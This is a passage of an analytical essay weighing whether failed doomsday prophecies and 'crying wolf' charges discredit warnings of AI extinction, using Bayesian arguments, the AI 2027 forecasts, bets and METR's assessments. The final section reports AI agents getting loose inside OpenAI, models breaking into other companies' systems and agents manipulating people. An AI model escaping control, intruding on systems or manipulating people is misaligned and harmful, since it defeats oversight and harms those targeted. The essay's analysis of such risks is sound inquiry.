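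The post's reasons for calling the argument weak vary in quality. One is that trends often break, as the growth in America's horse and mule population did. This example shows very little, because many other trends continue. Another reason comes from Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI and compares technologies by their "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, explosives more than a sword, and a nuclear arsenal could level many cities. If the trend continues, some technology will eventually be able to harm the whole Earth. Leahy's induction shows that the same history can support opposite forecasts, depending on which trend you extend. It doesn't show that AI is that technology, or when the danger will arrive.

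Will Petillo gives a third reason, that doomsday warnings have usually been right when many relevant experts supported them. Petillo lists four warnings from memory, about overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, and counts all but the first as real threats to human existence. Those three dangers were real, but scientists have not shown that any of them would have killed everyone.

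A sceptic in the comments argues that complicated new machines nearly always break down early, so a rogue AI would probably crash before it conquered anything. This induction is more useful than counting failed prophets because it bears on a particular step in the argument. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the same experience when they doubt that engineers could control a superintelligence at the first attempt, since new safeguards would usually fail too.

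### Coffee and other failed fears

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote about a simpler version of the argument, which he had seen in an online thread about coffee. The thread implied that because people once wrongly thought coffee was dangerous, AI will be safe too. Alexander found this baffling, because the example shows only that some fears are unfounded, which everybody already knew. People have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

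He tried several charitable readings. One was that the example might make people less sure of themselves, but it would only trouble someone who was completely certain that AI was dangerous. Another was that it might be a small piece of evidence to add to others, but that depends on how the writer found it. If someone picks a past fear at random and it turns out to be unfounded, that is slight evidence that fears are usually unfounded, whereas finding one by looking for unfounded fears is practically no evidence. Nobody has the fair sample of fears needed to learn how often they come true.

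Alexander makes the same point about bias. A critic might argue for discounting warnings because people tend to panic. But people also tend to ignore dangers that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix, which could be a reason to take warnings more seriously. Without a fair sample, nobody can tell which tendency is stronger.

He admits that his own side argues this way too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligence is possible.

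Alexander is right about single examples, and his objection also applies to the lists compiled by people looking for failed predictions. But it doesn't improve the record of people who predicted human extinction, because a fairer sample would not include any successes.

### Trusting a speaker and following an argument

A speaker's record matters most when listeners have to take their word. Most people who hear Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent can't check it, so they need to know how good he and people like him are at making such estimates. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne points out that people get most of their beliefs from others and often reject what they hear by calling the speaker biased. This can be reasonable if there is evidence of the bias, but people are tempted to look for bias only in those they disagree with.

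The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but also says a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The failed prediction is a good reason not to believe in AI extinction merely because he does, but a much weaker reason to reject an argument he has published, because readers can examine its steps.

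People make mistakes when they examine arguments. William Miller spent five years looking for objections to his own argument and still missed the fatal one. Klement describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem and wonders whether the proof works. Whether the proof is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the mathematician's confidence in it should depend on how often such proofs have held up, and should be lower if this one was written in a hurry.

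Alexander describes a similar experience in an older essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that professional historians reject, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concluded that if false arguments on a subject seem as convincing to him as true ones, he learns nothing from being convinced and should stick with his starting estimate.

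Suppose a reader thinks that 1 in 100 arguments for human extinction is sound, and that a sound one would convince her nine times out of ten. She reads one and is convinced. The chance that it is sound depends on how easily flawed arguments convince her:

| Flawed arguments that would convince her | Chance that this one is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% |

Failed predictions are evidence about how much to trust the feeling of being convinced. Ehrlich's book and *The Limits to Growth* persuaded many intelligent people, so a reader who finds the case for AI extinction convincing should trust that feeling less than she might on another subject. She can judge the case better by checking each step separately and reading critics such as Barnett and colleagues.

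Alexander decided to trust the professors on ancient history. That is harder with AI because the experts disagree, and the median expert in the 2022 tournament neither dismissed the danger nor was almost certain of it. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and doesn't recommend giving up on arguments altogether. He is glad that some people take strange ideas seriously, because only they can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

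### The critics' best answer

Landau-Taylor wants people to judge each prediction on its merits, but in Palladium he still finds a legitimate use for the history of such predictions. He argues that stories about technological apocalypse have had a huge audience since the world wars, and that intellectuals and the public have accepted many of them despite "gaping holes" in the arguments. An argument for doom can therefore become famous because it is gripping, whether or not it is sound. Readers should expect such arguments to have missing steps more often than arguments about less gripping subjects, such as drainage. They should insist on seeing every step, even when the argument comes with graphs and prestigious names.

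This is a good answer, and it avoids the genetic fallacy, because Landau-Taylor uses the history to decide how closely to examine the argument rather than to declare its conclusion false. Readers should be equally strict with reassuring arguments, since many people have invested in AI companies and are eager to hear them.

The popularity of doom stories is a reason to doubt the steps in the argument for AI extinction that nobody can check yet, above all the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It is no longer a reason to doubt a step once somebody has checked that step against good evidence.

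## False alarms about AI and what they show

Critics can also point to a shorter record of warnings about AI itself. Companies have released a series of powerful models, people have warned about many of them, and humanity has survived. Failed predictions of this kind would count for more than Harold Camping's, because they would clearly belong to the same reference class as predictions of AI extinction.

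### The charge of crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

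An AI safety advocate answered both of them in early 2025. The advocate could find nobody who had expected trains or electricity to wipe out humanity, although Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers insane, and New Yorkers protested about overhead wires after one killed a repairman in public in 1889. A closer precedent was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that he was wrong, but there is no such agreement among experts on AI.

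To answer Roose, the advocate asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody gave a clear one. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the question and many of them already agreed with the advocate.

Most of the replies were about proposed rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, had recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released larger models without disaster. The advocate thought the recommendation was a mistake but not a failed prediction. That is fair, since people can require fire doors in a building without predicting that it will burn. In another reply, someone claimed that the protest group StopAI had once written on its website that any model above the same threshold risked sudden extinction. If the group did write that, it was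 a false alarm, but the wording is no longer on the site.

Most people who warn about AI avoid giving dates, which makes their lack of failed predictions less impressive. One advocate did accept a deadline, agreeing that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement raised a false alarm.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

People who accuse AI companies of false alarms often start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, and had never suggested that GPT-2 could end the world. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen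 no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company may have been too cautious.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation but did not say when this might happen, or that GPT-4 would cause it. A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody has built such an AI, so his prediction has not been tested. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, said that year that he expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

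### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many more checkable claims. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, which is different from saying it would probably arrive by then. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers could think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

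The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two of its authors thought AI had an even chance of matching top human experts at almost all mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
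| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new forecast that AI would learn to program by itself in the early 2030s. The forecasters objected that such articles compared their old most likely year with a new median. They were right about the comparison, but their medians had also moved later, by two years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland.

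The forecast dates then became earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless people deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at practically everything before 2028.

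Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75 percent. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 percent. They judged the scenario very accurate about the automation of programming in early 2026 but mostly wrong about the middle of the year. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, though the scenario said it would. AI companies were less secure than the scenario had described. A survey also showed no rise in how much the public was thinking about AI, and they called this miss their biggest error.

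Unlike Camping and Joshua Mhlakela, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates before those dates arrived, in both directions, and explained what evidence had changed their minds. But a forecast that moves by two years or more and back again in under two years is too imprecise for planning around an exact year. The revisions also concern only what AI will be able to do, and do not test whether such an AI would kill anyone.

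### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan (2017) describes a bet often cited as proof that Yudkowsky expected the world to end by 2030. Bryan Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after an apocalypse. Caplan wins if any "biological humans" are still alive on the Earth's surface, so the bet is about extinction rather than collapse.

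If savings earn 2 percent a year above inflation, $100 in 2017 is worth $129 in 2030. The bet then favours Yudkowsky if the chance of extinction is above about 35 percent and Caplan if it is lower. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent should therefore be happy to take Caplan's side.

But Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly made Caplan's winning streak depend on the world's survival. He had lost one of those two bets by underestimating AI, wagering that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol.

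Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet with the same deadline. Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation. The bet has less than four years to run, so its terms favour Colbourn only if the chance of extinction is about 46 percent or more. In 2024 he made a larger bet, taking €10,000 and promising to repay €20,000 if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to repay it. The money went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI, and his main aims were to fund that work and show that he was serious. Bets made for publicity are a poor measure of what people believe, but his stated estimate is clear enough to check in just over a year.

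Caplan asks why people who expect doom don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. A person who puts the risk at 10 percent has little reason to borrow heavily, since they will probably have to repay the loan.

One of Caplan's readers described a bet that comes closer to testing Yudkowsky's main claim. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals and the world survives.

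The table marks each warning as it stands in December 2026. It includes Yudkowsky's early prediction about nanotechnology, which critics often cite against him.

| Warning | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology will destroy humanity | 2010 | Failed, though it was not about AI |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 | None | Never an end-of-world prediction |
| Open letter, 2023: pause training beyond GPT-4 | None | Never a prediction |
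| Yudkowsky in *Time*, 2023: superhuman AI would kill everyone | None | Open, since nobody has built it |
| StopAI: models above 10²³ calculations risk extinction | Immediate | Failed, if critics report it correctly |
| Hinton, 2023: AI will be more intelligent than people | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Apparently failed |
| *AI 2027*: most likely year for human-level AI | 2027 | Open |
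| Colbourn: about a 50 percent chance of extinction | End of 2027 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan | 1 January 2030 | Open, and perhaps not a real forecast |

Hardly any warnings of extinction by AI have therefore failed so far, and none has come true. Several of those still open have deadlines within the next four years.

### The doctor and the rising dose

However, Roose's charge doesn't depend on dates, because he was describing people who hear a warning before each new model and then see nothing terrible happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also by Scott Alexander, defends such warnings with a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug.

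In Alexander's example, a doctor advises a patient against taking 100 mg of a drug, because nobody knows whether that dose is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same advice about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that a dose might be dangerous is not a failed prediction just because that dose was safe.

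How much trust the doctor should lose depends on how much risk they claimed. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a risk r and that it carries no risk at all. After n safe steps, Bayes' rule gives the first theory a probability of

(1 − r)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − r)ⁿ)

Alexander works this out for the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear bomb. Suppose a listener gives equal odds to a 2 percent risk per weapon and to no risk at all. Three safe deliveries in a row have a probability of 0.98³ = 0.94 if the risk is real and 1 if it isn't. Seeing them therefore lowers the listener's belief in the risk only from 50 percent to 0.94 / 1.94, or 48.5 percent.

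| Risk claimed at each step | Belief in it after 1 safe step | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Someone who claimed a 90 percent risk each time is almost wholly discredited after three steps, and deserves to be.

The formula assumes the same risk at every step, but in the story the risk grows. Suppose the doctor put the chance of death at 1 percent for 100 mg, 2 percent for 250 mg, 5 percent for 500 mg and 20 percent for 1,000 mg, while a colleague says the drug is harmless at any dose. A patient who trusts them equally should expect a 0.5 percent risk from the first dose. After surviving three doses, the patient should trust the doctor slightly less, 48 percent instead of 50, but should expect a risk of nearly 10 percent from the fourth. That is about twenty times the risk from the first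 dose, even though all the warnings so far have looked like false alarms.

Alexander gives a case where this defence fails. A woman he calls Penny Panic says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. This doesn't become more likely just because another election has passed, so listeners should start with some fixed probability and stop trusting Penny if she keeps claiming a high one.

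The defence is also useless for warnings that give no probability. A doctor who only ever says that a dose "might not be safe" can't lose credibility, but tells the patient little. Many warnings about AI models have been like this. If the people issuing these warnings gave a probability for a stated harm before each release, then after a few years others could tell who had been forecasting 2 percent and who 90 percent.

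Alexander applies his argument to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have required developers to take safety precautions with very large models. Critics had complained that safety advocates kept raising the model size that alarmed them. Alexander gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁵ calculations, but it was 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million. The mistake makes the bill look stricter than it was, since no known model had then reached the real threshold, but it doesn't affect his argument.

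### Whether the danger from AI is rising

The comparison with the doctor works only if each new AI model is something like a larger dose. Alexander thinks it is, because AI must become powerful at some level of technical progress, even if nobody knows which.

AI is becoming more capable, and faster than many forecasters expected. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

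These figures are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

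The METR assessment still surprised people who already expected rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. The assessment was the biggest reason for their return to 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Both conclusions depend on the METR assessment, so the three are not independent evidence. However, the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI, on different questions about different tests.

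It is also getting harder to tell how capable the models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded this about the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. In terms of Alexander's story, the dose is rising while it gets harder to tell how large it is.

More capable models are not necessarily more dangerous, since developers might be getting better at controlling them. Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals, and in August 2026 it raised that rating from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low,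 but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Their reason for agreeing matters to the crying-wolf debate. If past models had been safe because developers knew how to give them good goals, each safe release would be a reason to trust the next, more powerful one. If they were safe because they were too weak to do much harm, their safety is weak evidence about stronger models, just as surviving 250 mg is weak evidence about 1,000 mg. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought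 they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

The harm that models do has also grown. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write spam. By July 2026 its own models were breaking into other companies' systems. In a September review of the year since their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares write that agents had first got loose inside OpenAI in May. They also mention an Anthropic incident in which agents manipulated people. These failures are good evidence that the risk of serious harm is rising.

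They are much weaker evidence that the risk of extinction is rising at a similar rate. Every drug is lethal at some dose, and so is water, but nobody has shown that AI becomes lethal to humanity at some level of ability. Developers can also improve their safeguards between one model and the next, whereas the patient in the story takes more of the same drug. How much that helps depends on whether danger grows gradually enough for people to notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. If that happens, the last safe model could look much like the ones before it.
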